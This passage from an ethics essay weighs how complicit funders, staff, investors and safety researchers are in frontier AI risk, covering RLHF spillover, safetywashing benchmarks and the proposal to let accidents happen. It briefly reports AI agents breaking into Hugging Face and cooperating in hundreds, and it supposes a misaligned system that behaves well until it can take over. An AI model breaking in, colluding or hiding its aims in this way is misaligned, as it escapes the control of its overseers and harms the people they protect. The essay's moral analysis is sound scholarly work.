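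*Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) argues that Barry and Øverland's own view has the same weaknesses. If 67 people buy chickens and the butcher orders only 50 more, the last 17 buyers have no part in the extra deaths. If those buyers know this, Barry and Øverland can't explain what is wrong with their purchases, though many people would still object to their buying factory-farmed meat. Other considerations may also too easily outweigh a small chance of belonging to the group that causes harm. And it isn't obvious why belonging to that group is wrong if one's own share of the harm is tiny. For example, when Mary goes for a drive in the desert for fun, her exhaust might at most make a drought imperceptibly worse for a great many people.

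The objection about minute shares is less convincing for AI developers, because responsibility is divided among thousands of employees rather than billions of contributors. If the work of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 staff exposed eight billion people to a 1% chance of death, that would amount to 80 million expected deaths, or about 15,000 for each employee. But Barry and Øverland criticise a similar calculation by John Nolt, who divided the harm from American emissions by the number of Americans and concluded that the average person's emissions lead to the death or suffering of two people. An average does not show how many people would be saved if one contributor stopped. If someone equally good replaced an employee the next day, her resignation might save nobody.

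### An engineer, a founding donor and a share buyer

If an engineer improves a developer's most powerful model, but the developer could have hired someone just as good, she still contributes causally on Gardner's view, because the developer uses her work. *Whose Fault Is It?*, by Brölde, Persson and colleagues, would widen causal contribution to include helping to produce a result, and her code helps to produce the model even if somebody else would have written it. On Barry and Øverland's view, she is more likely than Tom to be among those who cause any harm, since her replacement is never hired. But because the harm would have happened anyway, she can more easily justify her work by the good it does others.

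Kutz would ask how the engineer understands her own work. If she means to help her colleagues build the model, she takes part in the project, even if she hopes the model will be safe. The danger is foreseeable, because developers publish warnings about it. Someone who joined only to audit the company's safety claims shares less in the project. Glover would judge the engineer more leniently if her presence changed nothing, but he would first ask what else she could do with her skills and whether her example would encourage others to join.

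An engineer who says she is easy to replace should apply that reasoning to the good she does as well as the harm. She cannot claim that anyone could have improved the model and also that her presence makes the company much safer, unless she can say what she does that her replacement would not.

A founding donor can less easily claim that somebody else would have provided the money. In the urn model, a new laboratory with no other money has no chance of a breakthrough, and its first $30 million gives it a 26% chance. Later investors may supply a thousand times as much and raise that chance by less. They may also have invested only because the early money kept the laboratory going long enough to attract them. The founding donor may therefore be like a man, in Barry and Øverland's terms, whose load of waste is needed to flood the island. Barry and Øverland would then hold the donor to the full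 duty not to harm, if funding the laboratory counts as doing harm and not merely enabling it.

Tallinn's reason for investing, that his money would displace careless investors' money, is the best kind on Gardner's account, but it may not fit the facts of Anthropic's first funding round. It requires that careless investors were ready to fund Anthropic on similar terms. The other investors in that round included Moskovitz, who also says he invested to promote safety. If people like Moskovitz would have put in more money without Tallinn, then he displaced investors who did care about safety. If Anthropic would instead have been a much smaller company, he displaced nobody. Glover would have to settle which is true, because his verdict depends on what the money changed, but Kutz would not, because Tallinn meant to help start the company and knew that it planned to build powerful systems.

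Someone who buys shares in a listed company usually gives it no money. People who bought Anthropic's shares in its November 2026 offering funded the company, but someone who bought them on the stock market the following week paid another investor. Her purchase can still help the company by raising the share price, which makes it cheaper to raise more money and to pay staff in shares. But a $10,000 purchase is about one part in 110 million of a company worth $1.1 trillion, and another investor would probably have bought the same shares at almost the same price. By Glover's principle, causing even a tiny lasting rise in the price would count as causing a fraction of any harm that resulted. If other investors soon sell and push the price back down, her purchase may not contribute to any harm.

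Gardner would therefore probably not call the buyer an accomplice to what the company does, but he allows a different complaint. He suggests that a multinational may do wrong by profiting from cheap infrastructure that a government built with slave labour, even if the multinational had no part in the slavery. Someone who expects to gain from a developer's reckless race could face the same complaint, even if her purchase does nothing to speed up the race.

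On Kutz's view, a lot depends on whether the buyer is taking part in the company's project. *Participation and Collective Harm* quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's question, "whom should we count as members of these groups?", and notes that it has proved very hard to answer. A saver whose pension fund happens to hold Anthropic has hardly joined its project. An enthusiast who buys shares to support the company and urges his friends to do the same comes closer, though he has no real say because the founders control the vote.

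On Barry and Øverland's view, the ordinary buyer has only a weak reason not to buy, since she is very unlikely to be among the people whose actions cause the harm. Keeping the profit is harder to defend, because they think that even someone with a very small chance of contributing to harm should share their gains with those who are harmed. AI could harm almost anyone, so the closest she could come to sharing her gains with those people might be to spend some of the money on making AI less dangerous.

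## What makes one contributor more complicit than another?

An engineer who improves a developer's best model and a manager who runs its offices both help the company, but few people would blame them equally. To compare such people, Lepora and Goodin first ask whether someone is responsible for contributing at all. If she is, they consider how bad the wrong was, how much she contributed to it and how far she shared the wrongdoer's aims.

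### Who has a case to answer?

Lepora and Goodin set three conditions for complicity. The person must contribute voluntarily and not by accident, know that they are contributing to someone else's action, and know that the action is wrong. Culpable ignorance of either fact counts as knowledge.

A contributor can be complicit without wanting the wrong to happen. If she signs a cheque foreseeing that the recipient will buy weapons and kill people, she is complicit even if she wanted no one to die. She also does not have to join the wrongdoer's project, although Kutz thinks she does. A householder who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. So a donor cannot clear herself by saying she never worked for the developer. Open Philanthropy could not use this defence anyway, because its executive director sat on OpenAI's board.

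Lepora and Goodin deliberately set this threshold low. According to the review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, they hope that people will notice their complicity before it becomes hard to change course. Someone who crosses the threshold has to justify her contribution, but she may be able to do so. Philosophers call this kind of blame *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against her unless something else outweighs it.

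*Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies the framework to a fertility clinic that pushes its doctors to offer expensive extra treatments with little evidence behind them. A doctor who knowingly provides the treatments is complicit, even if she doesn't care about the clinic's profits. She has a duty to respond in some way, such as by challenging the policy, reducing her own part in it, or openly defending what she does while raising her concerns. A colleague who knows about the treatments but never provides them merely acquiesces, though he may still have a duty to speak up. An alignment researcher who hears that another team is skipping safety tests is in much the same position as that colleague.

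### How large is the contribution?

The most important measure of a contribution is its centrality, which Lepora and Goodin define as the proportion of the ways a wrong might come about, weighted by probability, in which the contribution would be necessary. Suppose a company might come to release a dangerous model in two ways. In the first, which has a weight of 10%, the company survives its early years only because of a donor's grant. In the second, which has a weight of 90%, it would have found the money elsewhere. The grant's centrality is then 10%. Moskovitz and his critics were in effect arguing about centrality when they discussed whether OpenAI needed Open Philanthropy's money.

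An engineer whom the company could easily replace has low centrality, but not zero, because the company might fail to find a replacement in time. Lepora and Goodin compare such people to a back-up assassin, who would have mattered if the first assassin's gun had jammed.

Proximity depends on how much still has to happen between the contribution and the wrong. If many other people must make choices first, the contributor can be less sure that her act will lead to anything bad, which reduces her responsibility. Someone who donated to OpenAI in 2017 was far from any model it might release in 2026, whereas an engineer who trains that model is very close to it.

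A contribution also counts for more if nobody can reverse its effects. Open Philanthropy could decline to renew its grant, but a researcher who publishes a better way of training models cannot then stop other companies from using it. Lepora and Goodin's summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise*, adds frequency as a factor. An employee contributes every working day, and the OpenAI grant was spread over three years.

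The book also distinguishes people who make a plan from those who only follow it. One scientist might help plan a nuclear bomb, while another does a technical job to someone else's specification purely for the pay. Both are complicit, but the planner has a larger role. Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's directors are planners in this sense, unlike most of the companies' employees.

### The formula

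Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) describes blameworthiness as a function of responsibility, badness, contribution and shared purpose. Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes out the function like this:

blameworthiness = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility appears in both halves of the formula, so someone who acted under duress, or who could not have known what she was contributing to, gets no blame. Someone who shares none of the wrongdoer's purposes can still be to blame under the first half. Because a person must contribute something to be complicit, the formula should not be applied to a stranger who cheers a developer on without affecting it.

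Badness refers to the wrong itself, not to how much blame the wrongdoer deserves. Lepora and Goodin imagine that Sam forces Jim to shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam deserves more blame because Jim acted under duress. Similarly, a funder who understood the danger could deserve more blame than a developer who failed to understand it through no fault of its own.

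### Four contributors compared

The table below applies the formula to four people, using invented numbers and assuming that the developer is wrongly imposing a grave risk. Responsibility and contribution range from 0 to 1, and shared purpose ranges from 0 to 100. The badness of the wrong is 100 in every case.

| Contributor | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose, if the aim is to be first | Blame if the aim is safety | Blame if the aim is to be first |
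|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor in 2017 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 20 | 1 | 11 |
| Capabilities researcher in 2026 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 80 | 0.9 | 72.9 |
| Alignment researcher in 2026 | 0.9 | 0.002 | 30 | 0.18 | 27.2 |
| Office manager in 2026 | 0.6 | 0.0005 | 10 | 0.03 | 6 |

The donor supplied a lot of money early, but knew less than the 2026 employees do. The capabilities researcher works closer to the danger, but is one of thousands of staff. The alignment researcher contributes less, mainly by making models reliable enough to sell and perhaps through research that also improves capabilities. She also accepts that her company has to stay near the front of the field for her work to matter. The office manager keeps the building running and mostly wants a steady job.

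The two columns on the right differ only in which purpose the contributors share with the developer. Wanting to build advanced AI safely is not a wrongful purpose, so someone who shares only that aim scores zero for shared purpose, and her blame comes entirely from her tiny contribution. If the developer's real aim is to build the technology first, even if that puts everyone else at risk, sharing that aim accounts for almost all of her blame. The capabilities researcher's score rises about eightyfold, from 0.9 to 72.9, although she does the same work.

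How complicit most employees are, then, depends on what they and their company are trying to do. Those aims are hard to determine at Anthropic. According to Nolan, Jacob Coxon thinks staff there race because they expect no rival to be as responsible, so they want to be first so that they can make AI safe. An employee might share the company's hope for safety and dislike the race, or she might enjoy winning and mention safety when friends ask about her job.

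Lepora and Goodin accept that one act can serve several purposes and that people share purposes to different degrees. One way to find out what an employee wants is to ask what she would do if speed and safety conflicted. A researcher who would welcome an agreement that slowed every developer, including her employer, probably cares more about safety than about winning. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Their signatures are some evidence that they do not simply want to be first, though signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than turning down a project that would put one's company ahead.

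### Problems with adding the two halves

The formula adds two quantities that have no common unit. Nobody knows how many points of shared purpose equal one point of badness multiplied by contribution, and the answer can change who ranks as most complicit. In the case where the aim is to be first, rating the badness of the wrong at 100,000 instead of 100 moves the donor from third place to the top, even though nothing else has changed. She scores 1,010, the capabilities researcher 972, the alignment researcher 207, and the office manager 36.

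The risk of extinction makes this problem much worse. If we measure badness in expected deaths, a 10% chance of extinction counts as 800 million, and the first half of the formula gives the office manager a score of 240,000. Someone who knowingly played an indispensable part in one murder would score 1. Almost no one believes that booking meeting rooms for an AI company is 240,000 times worse than helping to kill a person.

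We could avoid some of this by multiplying shared purpose by badness as well. Greater badness would then raise everyone's score in the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. This would also fix the formula's odd result that sharing a shoplifter's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a murderer's. But we would still have to decide how much weight to give shared purpose relative to contribution, and the office manager's score would still be enormous.

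We can still make some comparisons despite these difficulties. The capabilities researcher is as responsible as the alignment researcher, contributes more and shares more of the wish to be first, so she is more complicit however we weigh the factors. The donor's ranking is much less certain, because she contributed more than any of the employees but knew less and had different aims.

The formula works better as a list of questions than as a way of calculating a score. *On complicity and compromise* calls it a "decision heuristic" in its abstract, and the reviewer for *Ethics & International Affairs* found the framework "a bit clunky" but helpful for thinking through a predicament. The formula also ignores any danger that a contributor's work removes, which is partly why the alignment researcher scores higher than the office manager. A reviewer of the philosopher Gregory Mellema's *Complicity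 and Moral Accountability* points out that people deciding whether to contribute want to know if it would be justified, not just whether anyone would blame them.

### What did contributors know?

Lepora and Goodin judge a contribution by what the person could reasonably have expected when she made it. A donor in 2017 therefore does not become more blameworthy because ChatGPT later started a commercial race, unless she should have foreseen something like it. For Lepora and Goodin, ignorance of a fact is culpable only if the person could have discovered it and should have spent the time and effort to do so. A donor about to give $30 million should make more effort to find out than someone giving $30.

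People were already debating some of the danger publicly. In December 2015, more than a year before the OpenAI grant, the blog post *Should AI Be Open?* argued that OpenAI's approach made most sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, and asked what would happen if neither were true. The essay *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* criticised the grant, and by April 2017 its readers were debating what Open Philanthropy had bought. Another essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, contrasted OpenAI with people who had called for work on aligning AI before anyone rushed to make it more powerful.

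Open Philanthropy also had its own experts. Dewey (2017), the officer in charge of its work on AI risk, described that work in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. He distinguished the danger that AI systems might not do what people want from the danger that governments and companies might respond badly to the arrival of powerful AI.

The donor knew that OpenAI was making AI more powerful, and could have known that powerful AI might be uncontrollable and that some critics thought OpenAI would make matters worse. But the commercial race that followed was much harder to predict. The donor is therefore partly responsible, so her number in the table is 0.5. Someone who thinks a commercial race was an obvious possibility would choose a higher number.

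An employee in 2026 can far less plausibly claim ignorance, after Evan Hubinger's public warning about extinction and the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Samuel Marks has also written that researchers have no reliable way of aligning these systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

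If Marks is right that a developer's most senior employees are the most concerned, the people with the most influence over its plans also best understand the danger. In that case, they would score highly for both responsibility and contribution.

### Is it worse to help if you believe in the danger?

Suppose two engineers do the same work at the same company. Anna, like Hubinger, thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. Ben thinks the idea is science fiction. Anna may seem more to blame, because she knowingly helps endanger billions of people while Ben believes he is building a useful product.

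This conclusion would give engineers a reason not to read about AI safety. Lepora and Goodin avoid this conclusion by treating culpable ignorance as enough for responsibility. If Ben has never looked into the danger, even though his own company publishes warnings about it, he is responsible too. But if he has studied the evidence carefully and has good reasons to think the danger is slight, he may not be culpably ignorant, even if he turns out to be wrong.

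Lepora and Goodin also require that a contributor know the developer is acting wrongly, and Anna's belief in the danger does not amount to that knowledge. She may think the company is justified in going ahead because its rivals would be more reckless. If that view is reasonable, she is less responsible than someone who thinks the company is doing wrong and helps it anyway. Joe Carlsmith comes closer to meeting this condition, because he took a job at Anthropic while believing that no private company should have the power to impose such a risk. His justification therefore has to depend more on the good he expects to do there.

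Anna's belief may also change how she works. If she reports dangerous behaviour that Ben ignores, or refuses a task that he accepts, she contributes less to the risk than he does. But if she does exactly what Ben does and merely worries about it, her concern for safety is no defence, and her critics could fairly fault her for failing to act on risks she understood.

### Who do experts think is responsible?

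In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries who is responsible for addressing 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

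For each risk they knew about, the experts rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did for most of them. Members of the public and others affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3. The other four kinds of actor were developers of specialised AI, organisations that deploy AI, its users, and infrastructure providers, which supply computing power or data.

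The experts did not rate funders or investors, and they rated each developer as an organisation, without distinguishing between founders, researchers and office managers. The study therefore gives no direct evidence about how the experts would judge Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn or Jacob Coxon.

Saeri and colleagues asked experts for a single rating of responsibility that combined who ought to lead in addressing a risk, who has the skills and resources to do so, and who helps to cause the harm. A regulator could therefore score 5 because it has the power to prevent a disaster, even if it did nothing to bring one closer, so the rating does not measure blame. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) distinguishes the responsibility that comes with a role, such as a safety engineer's, from liability and moral accountability for what has already happened.

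Infrastructure providers are the closest match to funders in the study, since they also supply developers with the means to build AI. The experts gave them comparatively low responsibility. But a cloud company that sells computing power to anyone who pays differs from a donor who picks one developer and asks for a seat on its board. Saeri and colleagues also observe that disagreements about responsibility are mostly about values, such as how much weight to give distant causes of harm, and that more data would not settle them.

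## Does safety research itself help build more dangerous systems?

Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, an alignment researcher looks much less complicit than a capabilities researcher, but only if safety work contributes little to a developer's dangerous systems. Some critics think it contributes a lot. They worry mainly about capability spillover, which occurs when work meant to make AI systems safe also makes them more capable. They also argue that safety work can affect which systems companies release and how alarmed the public becomes.

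Suppose a conscientious carpenter works for a woman who sells boats with rotten hulls. He repairs the steering, so the boats handle well and sell quickly, and she spends the profits on bigger boats with equally rotten hulls. When the harbour master refuses to let a boat leave without a pump, the carpenter fits one and the boat sails. He also plugs every small leak, so passengers never get the wet feet that would make them demand an inspection before a hull breaks up in deep water. Each repair is good work but may lead to more drownings.

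A safety researcher could have similar effects. If she makes a model reliable enough to sell, the income helps pay for a more powerful one. A safeguard she develops might persuade a company or regulator to allow a release that it would otherwise have refused. Or she might prevent minor accidents that would have led governments to restrain developers before a major accident occurred.

### From Atari games to ChatGPT

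Critics' main example of a safety technique that made AI profitable is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between its answers. Paul Christiano began working on it at OpenAI in 2017 because he thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge what it does. Most researchers he spoke to thought this would be too expensive to be practical. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), he and his colleagues used the method to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Collecting 5,000 judgements took about five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage.

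An early attempt with language models was disappointing, but a larger team at OpenAI completed its first such project in 2019, and some of its members later began applying the method to products. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the result, a set of models called InstructGPT. They started with GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word on web pages and often failed to follow instructions. They hired 40 contractors and then trained the model in three steps:

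1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings.
3. GPT-3 learned by trial and error to produce answers that the second model rated highly.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks that required it to use only information from a given text.

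RLHF mostly made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use. The small model's results do not mean that it knew more or could solve harder problems. The training even made the models worse at some standard language tests, an effect that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax" and managed to reduce greatly. But making a model easier to use can be as valuable as a new ability to a company with a product to sell.

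InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's Alignment team. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data, and released it in November 2022.

### How much did RLHF speed AI up?

Christiano defended his work in early 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers needed to build the basic method and see where it failed before they could make much progress on harder problems, such as supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge. He also thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it. If safety researchers had avoided it, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress might then have been more sudden. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI on RLHF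 and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

One commenter was astonished by this, because ChatGPT seemed to differ from GPT-3 mainly in its use of RLHF. The commenter thought that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and that it had brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought it forward by one to four weeks. He thought people were impressed mainly because ChatGPT was easy to use and they had not noticed how good language models had become.

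Both were guessing, but they discussed some evidence. Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other with RLHF, and said the second was only modestly better. The commenter replied that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, apparently trained without RLHF, had behaved so badly that it was hardly a viable product. But nobody in the discussion knew exactly how Microsoft had trained it, and another participant thought Microsoft had simply done it poorly.

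They also disagreed about whether anyone else would have developed RLHF for language models. The commenter said that the only other leading laboratory that had was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without Christiano's help. But the commenter considered Schulman safety-motivated too, so Schulman's example does not show that people indifferent to safety would have done the same.

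Another reader argued that Christiano's contribution either made no difference, because others would have done the work anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner can matter a great deal, and that one has to weigh any harm against the benefits. He is right about both, but an earlier start helps products as well as safety research. His defence is strongest if his work gave safety researchers several more years to study RLHF, while companies would have adopted it at about the same time without him.

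The researchers could foresee more of their work's consequences as time went on. In 2017, someone training a program to play Atari games could hardly have predicted ChatGPT. By March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had shown that people strongly preferred models trained with RLHF. Christiano's critic also recalls arguing with RLHF researchers for about two years that their work would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Researchers who heard that argument and carried on had more to justify than those who started the work. Christiano thinks the argument against safety-motivated people helping to train language models at all is better than the argument against their work on RLHF.

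### Do safety tests measure safety?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether more capable models also do better on safety benchmarks. It combined 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capability score and compared this with safety scores across dozens of models. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two scores ranked the models in the same order, while a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tend to score lower on safety.

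| What the safety test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 29% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −31% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −67% |
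| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Scores on around half the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could therefore build a more capable model, report higher scores on those benchmarks and present them as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

These correlations do not measure spillover directly. More capable models do better on TruthfulQA, but that doesn't prove that research on truthfulness makes models more capable. A low correlation also doesn't show that work in an area is harmless. More capable models are not better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, but research on resisting them could still lead a company to release a powerful model it would otherwise have held back.

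The models in that study are now more than two years old, and later work gives more reason to be careful with benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that safety tests with the same label often rank models quite differently. BBQ-accuracy, a bias test, agrees more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new models.

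How researchers score a safety benchmark also affects how strongly the results correlate with general capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied R-Judge, which tests whether models can judge if records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, overall accuracy correlated at 0.71 with a standard test of general knowledge, while the share of safe records correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. On the benchmark's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models tested.

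*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for safety projects whose measured correlation with capability is below a set threshold. Funders who want a simple rule like this have a problem, because a project based on R-Judge could pass or fail depending on which score its researchers chose.

Spillover also makes it harder for governments to require safety work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that sets a fixed safety share of a developer's computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the cases Gan tests, committing early has little downside if safety work does not advance capability. If it does, the regulator also has to learn how large the spillover is before it can tell which rules are workable.

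### "A Climb to Armageddon"

Safety work that adds nothing to a model's abilities might still help a developer build a more powerful model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that unsolved alignment problems may themselves slow capability development, because developers cannot make good use of uncontrollable systems in research or products. If so, a researcher who solves those problems would also speed up capability development.

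Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that this could make safety work actively dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

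1. A safety failure will occur, such as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not do it.

An optimist can deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and has to become nearly perfect as the stakes rise. Suppose AI would certainly kill 10,000 people without a safeguard, but with the safeguard it might instead kill a million people later. The safeguard would reduce expected deaths only if it kept the chance of the later disaster below 1%. That threshold assumes the early disaster is certain. If the early disaster had only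 a 1% chance, the safeguard would have to keep the later risk below 0.01%, but there would also be much less reason to call the climber doomed.

One could also reply that a more powerful system's failure need not be worse, because people can limit the damage, for example by restricting what the system can reach or making it easier to shut down. Cappelen and colleagues accept that fixing handles to the cliff might help the climber, since she could grab them as she fell, even if they also let her climb higher. They also discuss a case in which the size of the first disaster is a poor guide to the total harm. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving the village makes the first attack much larger, but we should obviously save it. They answer that with AI, we cannot be sure the later disasters will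 happen regardless.

The third premise is the weakest because it does not hold for every safety measure. A commenter in a forum discussion of *AI Safety* objected that the main measure many people want is a pause, which would limit how powerful AI systems become. The premise also fails if competition would lead developers to release their models with or without a safeguard. The argument therefore works best against safeguards that determine whether a developer releases a model.

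Cappelen and colleagues think rejecting the argument's last premise would be a desperate way to escape it, but there is a serious objection to applying that premise here. Someone who withholds a safeguard lets the victims of the early accident die for other people's benefit. Many people think this can be wrong even if it saves more lives overall.

### Should anyone let small accidents happen?

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that early accidents could save lives. Safety researchers who prevent them may leave the public complacent and make a ban on dangerous AI research less likely, so it might be better to allow accidents and use them to win support for a ban.

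Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, call the usual approach "accident prevention" and this alternative "accident leveraging". They find it plausible that a ban needs visible harm to win support, but they doubt that it is morally permissible to allow serious accidents for the sake of a ban that might never come or might prove unnecessary. They also doubt that the plan would work, because companies could describe a small accident as a fixable technical fault, and a very large one might come too late. There might be no useful warning at all if a misaligned system behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over.

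The choice of whether to work on AI safety measures has been compared to an old problem for social movements. Socialists have worried that modest reforms would improve workers' lives but weaken their desire to replace capitalism. People who want to abolish animal farming worry that better conditions for animals will make farming look acceptable. Similarly, a safety measure might make AI development look acceptable to people who would otherwise demand that it stop. But rejecting a reform gives up a benefit now for a deeper change that may never happen. With AI, those who lose the benefit may be accident victims who never joined the movement.

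Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about jobs lost to AI to build support for a ban. They think this might even mean supporting faster automation in the short run. They consider this ethically dubious too, but less so than allowing accidents, because people generally accept that firms may replace workers with machines.

Sterri and Skjelbred also observe that people who did nothing to prevent an accident will struggle to use it convincingly in a campaign for safety. That is a good reason to try to prevent accidents and to publicise those that happen anyway. Safety researchers can also help people learn more from an accident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR's investigation gave the public a detailed account of how hundreds of the agents had cooperated.

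### Which safety work adds the least capability?

The case for safety research is strongest for independent testing for dangerous behaviour and investigation of accidents, because they do not themselves make a model more useful and can give people a reason to stop. However, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* warns that researchers who study dangerous abilities inside a laboratory can inspire colleagues to build them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that research on evaluating risks is much less useful when developers cannot hold back.

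Work that removes knowledge of biological weapons from models or makes them resist jailbreaks also has a good claim to improve safety without making models more capable, since Ren and colleagues found that scores in these areas do not rise with capability. But such safeguards can still make it possible for a company to release a model, so their effect depends on what the company would have done without them.

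Training on people's preferences has one of the weakest claims to improving safety without also making AI more capable, because people generally prefer more useful answers. Methods for supervising very advanced AI face a similar problem if researchers judge them by whether a model gets more answers right. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that some alignment techniques also give malicious users finer control over AI. It calls for research on preventing an AI takeover without providing such control, and for every technical paper on alignment to include a short assessment of these risks.

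To show that a technique adds little capability, researchers could compare a model before and after applying it, without using more computing power for anything else. They should test safety and general ability, and ask users which version they prefer. Users' preference for the trained model was the most commercially important effect of InstructGPT's training, and tests of ability alone would have missed it. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers tend to abandon such controlled comparisons over time, so a funder might have to make them a condition of its grants.

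To find out whether a safeguard makes a release possible, outsiders need evidence about the company's decisions. Before work on the safeguard begins, the company could record whether it would release the model without it, and outsiders could later compare that record with what the company did. They could also check whether bad test results had ever delayed or stopped a release. If bad results had never done so, the testers could not claim to be holding the company back, even if their work added little to its models.

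## Can lending a developer credibility make an expert complicit?

Testers who approve a developer's model also lend the developer some of their credibility. So does a respected researcher who takes a job there, sits on its board or praises it to a journalist. Most people cannot judge for themselves whether an AI company is careful, so they look at who trusts it. Lending credibility requires very little of an expert, but it may be worth more to the developer than her work.

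### How a reputation adds to danger

When the boat seller's friend assures buyers that she is honest, he makes them less safe only if they believe him and buy a boat they would not otherwise have bought, and the boat is worse than he led them to think. He endangers nobody if he talks only to people who have already paid, or if her boats are as sound as he says.

Developers want recruits and investors to trust them. They also want lawmakers and regulators not to impose burdensome rules, which is more likely if the public is not alarmed. Small effects on many people can add up. Suppose 1,000 researchers who worry about AI hear that someone they admire has joined a developer, and each becomes one percentage point more likely to work there. The developer gains ten researchers on average, although none of the ten may realise that the news made the difference. Whether AI then becomes more dangerous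 depends on what the ten work on and what they would have done instead.

On Lepora and Goodin's account, an expert who lends a developer credibility is some distance from any harm that follows, because other people must first decide to trust the developer, and the developer must then decide how to use their help. But people rely on the expert because she understands the technology and they don't. If she lets them believe more than her evidence supports, she can hardly claim ignorance.

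### Endorsing, condoning and tolerating

Suppose the friend knows about the rotten hulls and praises the seller's honesty at a dinner party. None of the guests will ever buy a boat, and the seller never hears about the praise. The friend has not helped drown anyone, so he is not complicit on Lepora and Goodin's account. A drowned customer's family could still resent what he said, because he treated the danger to their relative as if it did not count. Many people think endorsing a wrong is objectionable in this way even if it changes nothing.

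His next step depends on which complaint applies. If his praise led people to buy boats, he should try to warn them. If it didn't, nobody is in danger because of him, but he should take the praise back.

Condoning a wrong means knowing about it and treating it as needing no response, like a harbour master who finds rot in a boat and lets the matter drop. Someone who merely tolerates a wrong still objects to it but does not act against it. Neither person has claimed that the boat is good, but their silence can reassure buyers as much as praise would if buyers expect them to speak up. If the harbour master usually posts notices about unsafe boats, buyers will assume that a boat without one is safe. A safety organisation that criticises every developer except one may have the same effect.

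### The OpenAI grant as an endorsement

The forum commenter who thought that effective altruists' work at OpenAI mattered more than the 2017 grant also suggested that the grant might have led effective altruists to work there by serving as an implied endorsement. The commenter thought their presence had probably been good on balance, because they gained influence and did safety research, but did not think their capabilities work was good in itself.

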